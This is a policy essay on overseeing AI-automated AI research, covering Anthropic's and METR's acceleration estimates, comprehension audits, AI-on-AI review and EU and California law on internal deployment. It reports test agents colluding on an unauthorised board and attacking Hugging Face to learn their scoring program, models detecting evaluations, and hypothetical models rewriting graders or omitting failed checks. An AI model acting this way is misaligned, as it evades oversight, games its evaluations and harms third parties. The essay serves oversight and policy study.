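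Anthropic has set a threshold, intended as an early warning, at which AI doubles the pace of progress. Rodriguez reports that by then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July, when the report's coverage ended, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By METR's calculation, one of the leading indicators in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI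 development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, and there is a further defence of it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company was comparing the pace of its research with how fast the work would go without AI. METR's 1.9 compares the present with the past. If Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and is progressing at twice that old rate with it, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.67. "Less than two" and "about two" could therefore both be true of the company in the same month.

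That defence does not explain why the sentence about plausibly exceeding two appeared only in the private version. A reader of the public wording could not tell whether a company's speed-up was 1.2 or 1.97. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 narrowed the range a little by estimating a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. That estimate was consistent with the private report, but someone who read the August and September documents together would not have learned that Anthropic's estimate over the summer was already close to two.

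In other respects the Risk Report was candid. In August, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* credited the company with volunteering a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. The company disclosed Model 2, which it did not plan to release. It also admitted to an eleven-month lapse in which it ran 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Still, outsiders learned that the wording on acceleration was too mild only because METR had read both versions.

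In May, METR (2026) had already judged that the public evidence in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too crudely framed to show much about the overall level of risk.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since told investors, in the latest filing for its share offering, that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It added only that it was evaluating the implications, so it had evidently not published the promised analysis when Rodriguez wrote. The public account changed from "not yet" to "crossed" within about three and a half months,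 and readers still had little of the evidence they would need to tell when the change took place.

### What could be measured

Public reporting doesn't have to depend on one company's choice of index. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* to track how much research AI does, how fast AI progresses, and whether human oversight keeps up with the amount the work needs. The last column of the table is based on their descriptions of what each metric requires.

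| Metric | What it records | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Success at tasks such as replicating papers or choosing ideas | Outsiders, for models they can use |
| AI compared with people | Results for AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Outsiders, at considerable cost |
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's checks catch | The developer |
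| Misalignment evaluations | Models' tendency to deceive, sabotage work or game their scores | Outsiders, for models they can use |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Outsiders in part, from existing data |
| Staff views | Self-reported AI use and productivity gains | The developer, though others can design the survey |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in setting priorities, starting training runs and approving releases | The developer |
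| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including oversight | The developer |
| Defects in AI output | Share of AI-generated code and analysis with faults, by level of review | The developer |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage real research or hide misbehaviour | The developer |
| Researchers | Number, seniority and spread of performance | Outsiders can estimate numbers from public sources |
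| Use of compute | Division of computing power among research activities | Outsiders, roughly, from public sources |
| Capital share | Spending on compute as a share of all research spending | The developer |
| Permission lists | Actions AI systems may take, and with how much human approval | The developer |

Outsiders depend on the developer for eight of the fourteen metrics, including most of those that would reveal whether anyone is checking the work. Tests on released models are the simplest for outsiders to run, but they tend to become too easy as models improve. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models were already scoring too near the top of the company's best task-based tests for the tests to tell them apart. These tests also measure AI working alone, whereas researchers mostly use it as an assistant.

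Chan and colleagues think the metrics are most useful in combination. More AI in high-stakes decisions might be harmless if its output were getting more reliable, but worrying if defects were rising too. The number of subversion incidents a company reports also depends on how it defines and detects them. A company with a good detection system will find more incidents, so an honest developer can look worse than a careless one unless the reader also knows how hard each company looked.

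Chan and colleagues regard headcount, compute use and capital share as relatively straightforward for a company to track, and permission lists as among the most feasible ways to start tracking oversight. Linking defects to how much human review the work received takes the most effort, because every piece of AI-generated output would need a label that follows it through the company.

Sarma and colleagues found a lack of systematic reporting on AI's share of development work, the compute used for experiments that AI directs, and how far improvements in models trace back to ideas that AI generated. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the first of these for one company. The origin of ideas may be the hardest to report. When a researcher asks Claude for ten ideas, discards eight and merges the other two, it is not obvious whose idea the result was.

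### Would telling a regulator be enough?

Anthropic's reason for secrecy applies much less to showing its evidence to a government than to publishing it. A regulator with the legal power to demand the material could see what METR saw without revealing it to rival developers. Bank supervisors already work this way, using files that depositors never see. Chan and colleagues similarly propose that governments set up confidential reporting on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute use and capital share, and perhaps publish only industry totals.

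Confidential reporting would give the regulator the information it needs for its own purposes. Companies might even be more candid, since they have less reason to soften a report that competitors and investors won't read. The two versions of the August Risk Report suggest this. But a government office holding the research secrets of several frontier developers would be an attractive target for thieves.

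But the regulator also has to answer to someone, and a legislature that receives only its conclusion is in the same position as METR's readers. If the regulator announced that a developer's research was under control, legislators could not tell whether the evidence was strong, whether the staff had disagreed, or whether the regulator had simply accepted the company's account. METR told its readers that its team had disagreed internally, but an agency under political pressure may disclose less.

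Secrecy also keeps out people who might find mistakes. Neither Ord, who raised the objection about the larger training run, nor Tadepalli, who did the check, had access to Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks professionally, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong. If a specialist can misjudge the pace that badly from public information, a legislator deciding whether the subject needs attention this year is unlikely to do better.

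Much of what the public lacks would be of little use to a rival. A rival could not learn how to train a model from the private sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of two, from a count of sabotage attempts, or from a list of the actions that AI systems may take without approval, provided the list omits technical details. Anthropic's argument is much stronger for the techniques behind the speed-up. How a company divides its compute is an intermediate case, because it could reveal which line of research is working. Publishing industry totals would protect that information less than it seems to, since only a few companies train the most capable models. Each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn a good deal about the others, while the public would still not know which company was the outlier.

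Confidential disclosure could therefore be enough for technical methods, if the regulator can demand the material and publish its conclusions, its doubts and any mismatch between a company's public and private accounts. METR did the last of these with the August Risk Report, because Anthropic had agreed to terms that allowed it. The terms for the review METR published two weeks earlier had included a veto.

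## Whether overseers can understand what they approve

Even a regulator that could demand all of a developer's records would still have to understand them. It would probably rely on the developer's own staff to explain the work, and they may not understand it either. AI systems may produce more work than people have time to read, or work that even specialists couldn't follow, however long they had. So far there is plenty of evidence of the first problem but little of the second. OpenAI itself warned in September 2026 that AI could come to advance faster than people can understand or supervise, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

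### More code than anyone reads

Outsiders can measure overload best in open-source software, where both the code and the discussion of it are public. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer proposes and colleagues can review before anyone merges it. For merged pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed, the researchers divided the number of human reviewers' comments on particular lines by the number of lines changed.

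In early 2024, reviewers left about 4.0 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on pull requests with no detectable sign of AI and 1.4 on those with one. The share of pull requests that got any human review stayed close to 80% for those without detectable AI. It was lower for those with detectable AI, by a median of about eight percentage points, but that gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of active contributors. The share reviewed fell most for 42 accounts that submit code in bulk, from about half in early 2024 to a fifth in June 2026, though it was still 44% in repositories that were active throughout.

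The halving of comments per line overstates the change in reviewers' behaviour. Based on the monthly totals, reviewed pull requests without detectable AI received about 1.5 comments on average in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a fall of roughly a quarter. Over the same period, their average size grew from about 370 lines to 600. The decline in comments per line may be less worrying than it sounds, because the line counts include automatically generated files that nobody would normally read, and because a reviewer can read attentively and have nothing to say.

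Bodkin and colleagues describe their result as suggestive of reduced attention, which seems about right. They could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end. They treat that figure as a minimum because many tools leave no mark, so the group "without AI" certainly contains some AI-written code. Open-source projects also may not resemble the private research of frontier developers.

However, some of those developers' staff have described their own habits. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026 that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said he had to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first had produced. He thought that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". An Anthropic employee spoke of days when everything breaks and "I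 realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Three remarks from people who chose to speak can't establish how common this is. But Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic had reached the third step of his scale of AI adoption, at which automated systems review the work and people intervene only for exceptions.

### What reliance on AI does to skill

People who stop doing a job may also lose the ability to check it. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial automation in 1983, and *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested a version of it on 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without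 AI on concepts, code reading and debugging.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, but 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a person would most need to catch an AI system's mistakes. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to eleven minutes writing questions.

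How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about as well as the people without AI. These groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may have asked better questions. A larger trial also suggests that the kind of use matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to AI raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. It also reports that the gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, and that people who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

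These experiments involve people learning something new over a short period, so they don't show how quickly an engineer with ten years' experience of training code would lose the ability to judge it. The results apply more directly to researchers who join a developer now and learn its systems mainly by asking agents to change them.

### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues want developers to test understanding directly through comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research. If those people fail, nothing that depends on the research can be released. Lin and colleagues had already proposed periodically checking what people understand without AI help, but had not worked out an auditing process. Existing rules offer little to build on. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires people overseeing high-risk systems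 to be able to understand them, but does not specify how well.

Auditors would first learn how the company's systems work, much as a new technical employee does. They would then choose a *contribution*, such as a new training method, an added dataset, or an experiment and the conclusions drawn from it. One contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would answer for all of it, even if AI agents did nearly everything. Auditors would pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team merging far more code while its reviewers comment less.

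The auditors study the code, experimental logs and decision records without telling the team. Then they call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting might last up to ninety minutes and resembles a doctoral thesis defence. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. Auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team built it that way and how it fails, then ask follow-up questions. No single person has to know everything, but someone on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

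How much they need to know depends on the subject:

- **Deep understanding** of the design, the behaviour of the code and the process that led to it.
- **Familiarity** with the main findings and the analysis of results.
- **Limited understanding** of why the trained model behaves as it does. Contributors need not know more about this than the field in general.

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas and sets a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap means a failure. Auditors give credit only for what the team understood when it approved the work. After a failure, the team must stop developing the contribution, and the company must hold back every system that depends on it, including systems for internal use, until the team shows it has fixed the problem. The team can appeal to a review board, which would be a regulator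 if the law made audits compulsory, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Individuals face no disciplinary action, so they have less reason to bluff.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case that an AI model drafted and they edited. A team of five has built a system that tries many ways of fine-tuning a model. It gives each version a combined score for accuracy, passing tests of existing abilities, and safety, then automatically sends the best one to a queue that other teams use. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. Colleagues reviewed every pull request and saw nothing wrong, but the auditors noticed that the team's output had tripled while review comments per line had fallen.

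In the meeting, the team leader explains the design well and gives a sensible reason for combining the scores. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the leader says the system leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see this in the code, and a colleague finds that the system instead fills in each missing score with the median of the completed runs. A version that crashed before its safety test would therefore get the median safety score without taking the test, and could rank first. Nobody at the meeting knows whether that has ever happened. The team passes on design but fails on the behaviour of the code, so it fails overall. Before the system can send out another version, the team has to find out whether the system ever promoted an incomplete run, correct the scoring, and explain the correction to the auditors.

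### Would the audits work?

No developer has tried a comprehension audit, so any assessment has to rest on the design. Its statistics suit a company that is losing its grip on its research across the board. If a share *f* of contributions would fail and auditors choose *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, seventeen random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, it takes ninety audits to reach the same chance. But random audits are a poor way to find one particular bad change. In the invented case from earlier, a model rewrote the program that grades its successor's practice answers. If the company made 400 contributions in a quarter and auditors examined seventeen, they would have about a 4% chance of selecting the one with the new grader, and they would still have to think to ask about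 it. Warning signs would improve those odds only if the team's output looked unusual.

A company could also game the audits. It initially chooses who attends, though auditors can call others, and it might rely on a few people who explain things well. This would be less of a problem if those people had read the code before approving it. A team that had read only an AI-written summary would be harder to catch, because it could answer the opening questions and perhaps the follow-ups. Auditors are supposed to look for evidence that the team understood the work at the time, such as design documents and decision records, but AI agents can write those too.

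Auditors may also find it hard to distinguish ignorance from bad judgement. In a second fictional case, an engineer gets an odd test result, runs the test again, reports only the second result, and admits to having no justification for excluding the first. Bodkin and colleagues would pass this engineer, with a recommendation for more rigour, because the engineer understands what happened. Another auditor could reasonably disagree. Bodkin and colleagues' plan for a pilot requires auditors, grading separately, to agree on at least 90% of ratings.

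The audits themselves would require little work. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months, or around 1,000 hours, plus about 150 hours of the developer's staff time, excluding the work of getting the auditors started. Staff would spend more time on the reading needed to pass. An engineer who merges eight times as much code as in 2024 would have to read much more or merge less. The scheme is partly meant to have this effect, but the extra work would also tempt a company racing its competitors to weaken it, which is why Bodkin and colleagues eventually want the law to require it. They expect the possibility of an audit alone to make people more careful. In a 1996 experiment, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify an automated system's output.

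Even a perfect audit would leave out much of what the public cares about. A team could understand every line of its training code and still not know why the finished model deceives its users, and the team would pass under the limited tier. Regulators test nuclear operators' knowledge of reactors, which follow well-understood physical principles, but researchers have no comparable theory of what a language model learns. Whether the audit helps depends on where the fault is. The rewritten grader's fault was in its code, so an engineer who could explain how it treated incomplete reports would have noticed the problem. If the same behavior had come from patterns in the training data, there might have been no faulty line of code to explain.

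### Work that nobody could follow

More reading time would not help if AI systems began to reason in ways that people cannot follow at all. This is the case behind Rost's claim, mentioned earlier, that theories of government take similar cognitive abilities for granted. The full argument, from April 2026, gives a superintelligent system limited, legally defined authority over people, and runs roughly as follows:

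1. Power over people is legitimate only if they can assess the reasons for it, contest its use, or at least check its record.
2. To do any of these, they must be able to evaluate the authority independently.
3. They can do this with human officials because both sides think in broadly the same way. A 200-page court judgment may be hard going, but a diligent reader could follow it.
4. A superintelligent authority would be valuable precisely because it could reason in ways that people cannot. If it had to stick to reasoning they could follow, it would lose that advantage.
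5. People could therefore not evaluate it independently, and protections that depend on their doing so would fail together, even if the system meant well.

Rost calls the condition in the third step "cognitive comparability", and tests the imagined authority on six dimensions.

| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Reasons that the people affected can assess | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
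| Accountability | Openness, answers and possible sanctions | Compromised, but technical progress could help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Unsolved, and dependent on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest decisions | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them | Structural failure that better design might repair |
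| Institutional resilience | One failure does not bring down the rest | Structural failure that better design might repair |

Four of the six therefore fail no matter how anyone builds the system. Rost thinks institutions could repair two of them. Independent reviewers could protect subsidiarity by enforcing strict limits on what the system may decide, and several AI systems could check one another so that no single failure was catastrophic. Rost sees no institutional fix for legitimacy and non-domination, because nobody has worked out what it would mean to justify a decision to people who cannot understand the justification.

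One could object that an entity defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail a test of whether humans understand it. Rost replies that existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission get mixed results on the same six dimensions. This shows that the test can be passed, but the entity's failure on legitimacy still follows almost directly from its definition.

The fourth step is more vulnerable. A mathematician who could never have found a proof may still be able to check it. Similarly, a system could reach its conclusions in ways nobody can follow, then give people an argument they can verify. This works well for mathematics and much code, but badly for decisions whose effects take years to appear, which could include many decisions about how to train the next model.

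In AI research, Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of output to overwhelm reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. But Rost's distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility already applies to regulators that oversee language models. Reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools to see it, and incomprehensible if they could see all of it and still not follow it. Better tools might fix opacity. Today's models are certainly opaque, but it is much less clear whether any of their reasoning is incomprehensible.

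### How legislatures oversee experts now

Elected bodies already oversee people whose work they could not do themselves. They can check whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target and hire their own economists to question the bank's. Another method is to put the burden of proof on the expert. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to show that a product is safe and effective, with evidence that any qualified person can review. It takes advice from committees that meet in public and can order a recall later. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, mostly for radiology. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates this regime's accountability "strong", the highest of four grades.

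A legislature could oversee AI research in a similar way. It would not need to know why a training method works if it could hear from rival specialists, see test results and require the developer to prove its case before going further. That burden of proof is especially useful because anything the regulator cannot understand then counts against the developer. At present, work continues even when nobody outside the developer understands it.

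This reply is convincing for the problem of volume, but each method has a limit once the work becomes too difficult. Rival experts help only while some expert can follow the work. Test results help only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that access to their weights and training logs does not solve this problem. A central bank also knows that people are watching, but it can't keep inflation low only on the days when statisticians collect prices. Selsam (2026), in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, considers this the crucial and overlooked danger. He expects that "models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", and that future experiments will reveal almost nothing about how models would act without human constraints. This is one researcher's forecast, and it may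 be too pessimistic. Clubic's *Ce chercheur chez OpenAI est catégorique* reports that he admits he has no ready solution.

Putting the burden of proof on developers keeps working longest, because a regulator can refuse what it does not understand. But the regulator would still have to tell real proof from a persuasive imitation. If a developer had no evidence that people could follow, the regulator would have to either block the work indefinitely, even though it might be safe and very useful, or accept evidence it could not evaluate. None of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early 2025 were generative, so even the FDA's regime has not yet been tested on the harder case.

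Developers can influence how soon the problem arrives by choosing designs that are easier or harder to monitor. Three researchers who had left OpenAI published a letter asking its board and safety committees to suspend work on models that would reduce people's ability to monitor AI systems, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. OpenAI denied that their departure was related to their safety concerns. It said it agreed with the principle of keeping its most advanced models open to monitoring, which is weaker than a promise to stop developing models that are not.

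### Using AI to check AI

One answer to both problems is to have AI systems do the reviewing. They can read as fast as other AI systems write, and might follow work that people cannot. Developers already use AI to review code and the actions of agents. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that could let people supervise systems that outperform them, such as having one model criticise another's work before a person decides. Bodkin and colleagues found progress on these methods in limited settings, but no documented case of a frontier developer using one in production.

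Somebody then has to check the AI reviewer. A weaker model may miss what a stronger one has done. If the reviewer is as capable as the model it reviews, people need a reason to trust it, and a second AI reviewer would need checking too. Rost describes a similar regress for test scores. People need good measures to judge a system independently, but knowing whether a measure captures what they care about may require abilities they lack.

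Overseers can sometimes check an AI's work without having to trust another AI. If an AI reviewer reports a fault, a person can often confirm it by looking at the line in question, even if they would never have found it alone. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical result even if no one trusts the model that wrote the proof. A report of no faults is much harder to interpret, since the work may be sound or the reviewer may have missed something. The developer can plant known faults and count how many the reviewer catches, but this tests only for the kinds of faults that people or another model thought of. A reviewer from a different company is less likely to share the blind spots of the model that did the work, although models trained on similar data might still share some.

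Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review cannot replace human understanding unless someone shows that the review is adequate. They propose comprehension audits to check whether people who rely on AI reviewers still know what they are approving. The auditors may themselves use AI to explore the code and prepare for the meeting, though they must be able to justify the grade from their own understanding. But if the AI never points out how incomplete runs are scored, the auditors may never ask about it.

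## Whether the law reaches AI development before release

Even a regulator that fully understood a developer's research would need legal authority to act on it. In product law, that authority often begins when a company puts a product on the market, which makes sense if customers are the people most likely to get hurt. But internal deployment can begin months earlier. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. METR's review of four developers in early 2026 found that their best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones.

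### Harm without a release

An AI model can do damage before it is released. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

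Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it published in August. No agent had alerted a researcher, according to an account in the National Law Review that does not name the companies. Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent high-profile incidents, including this one, involved models that were not in public use. They conclude that rules that start at public deployment do not address the risks of automated AI research.

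Laws against breaking into computers apply whether or not the software involved is on sale, but prosecutors can normally use them only once someone has attempted an intrusion. AI law determines whether a public body has any say over the training and testing that happen before any such attempt, and the European Union and California have approached this differently.

### What counts as placing a model on the European market

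The EU's AI Act grew out of product safety law. Its duties on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, apply to a company that places one on the Union market. In the Act's definitions, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge.

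The Act also applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which means supplying it for first use, including for the company's own use in the Union. An AI system combines a model with the software and access it needs to do things. The article on the Act's scope does not refer to putting models into service, so a company could argue that it owes no duties for a model that only its own staff use.

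Pistillo calls the whole matter an open question, but thinks this argument fails for most frontier models. His main reasoning runs as follows:

1. A company that gives its staff in the Union an internal AI system has put that system into service for its own use.
2. A model needs access to code, computing power and other tools to do research. Once the company has connected it to these, the model is part of a system.
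3. Recital 97 of the Act covers a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service. The company should then count as having placed the model on the market.
4. The duties on general-purpose models therefore apply, even though no customer has ever used this one.

Courts use recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, to interpret its articles but not to override them. Recital 97 also contains an exception, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The duties should not apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and nobody's rights are affected. This exception seems the biggest obstacle to his argument, because he relies on the same recital for his third step.

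The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models adopts the exception but counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. The Commission will enforce the Act on this reading, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

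The outcome could therefore depend on whether building the next model is "essential". The Commission could argue that a company that sells access to AI models has to keep producing better ones, and that its internal model now does much of that work. The company could reply that its current products do not depend on the unreleased model, and that people could have built the successor without it, though more slowly. That reply gets weaker as AI does more of the research.

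The Act also requires a connection to Europe. According to Pistillo, one exists if a developer has staff there who use the internal system, or if the system runs abroad but the company shares its research output with European staff who then use it. A developer could avoid both by keeping the system and its output out of its European offices. The Commission might try to treat the successor model as output of the earlier one, since Europeans will use the successor once it goes on sale. But recital 12 describes output as things like predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and a new model does not fit that description very well.

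### The research exemptions

Even if internal use can bring a model under the Act, a developer might claim the research exemption. Article 2(8), which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Other EU law still applies to that work, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is far from clear that a laboratory test becomes a real-world test if the agent escapes.

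On Pistillo's reading, Article 2(8) exempts work on a model only until the company starts using it. Development and use can overlap, however. Anthropic deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training, and a growing number of staff used them as the weeks went on.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts any model or system that a company builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that also drafts contracts for the legal department does not qualify, because research is not its sole purpose. A model that a company trained only to do AI research might qualify, depending on what "scientific" means, which the Act does not define. However, recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately and brings it under the Act once the resulting system is in service.

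Pistillo looks for the missing definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. Pistillo draws two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose. Under these tests, training a model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour in a controlled setting would be scientific research, and making training use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented research.

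He sees problems with both tests. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, does pure science on an enormous scale. And a model might devise a new learning method as an experiment, and the company might then build its next commercial models on it. Still, a company would find it hard to describe a model as purely scientific if it uses the model mainly to build something it plans to sell.

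### What the Act requires of the models it covers

If the Act does apply, it demands a lot of frontier developers. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation, and the Commission decides. The developer must also test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

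Some of these duties apply well before release. The Act and its Code of Practice cover a model's whole life, including development, so a model that a company means to sell in Europe comes under scrutiny during training. It is unclear whether the duties also apply to models that a company never means to sell.

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and it deals with self-improvement more directly than the Act does. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Companies that sign it may continue to develop or use a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must report how the model has been used, including to develop other models, and outline how they intend to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. This information would give the Commission a useful picture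 of AI-assisted research, provided that the model doing the research falls under the Act.

A regulator also needs to know when an altered model becomes a new one. According to the *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If a company modifies a model three times, using a sixth of the original computing power each time, each modification falls below the threshold, but together they use half the original amount. The FAQ gives no rule for adding up successive modifications.

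Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to understand the AI systems they oversee. This requirement would be valuable in an AI laboratory, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Frameworks of this kind mostly sort AI by its purpose, such as lending or hiring, as the National Law Review observes, so an agent that writes training code would usually fall outside the class. The high-risk duties have also been delayed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

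### California's rules on internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, can apply before a model is released. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

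A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house, though the Act does not define "extensively". The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it tells the office.

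These duties go further than anything the AI Act clearly requires for a model that stays in-house. Their reach depends on what counts as catastrophic. SB 53 means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

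- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A sharp rise in the speed of research is not on this list. Under SB 53, a developer whose models doubled the speed of its research would have to tell the state only if it had assessed that effect as part of a risk of this kind. The definition also covers slow failures poorly. In the earlier hypothetical case, a model learns to leave failed checks out of its reports and passes the habit on. That flaw might do a great deal of harm over several years without causing a single incident large enough to meet the definition.

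Few people will see the summaries. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments of internal models public, but an amendment replaced this with confidential summaries. SB 53 exempts the summaries from the state's public records law and requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to staff who need to know. The office may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, so legislators may well never see them. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual report, but it covers only incidents.

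### Would the Hugging Face attack have been reportable?

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, including those that arise from internal use. They must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and the attack qualified as a critical safety incident, a report would have been due by 4 August.

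It is unclear whether the attack qualified. Two of the four categories of incident require death or bodily injury, and public accounts of the attack mention neither. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

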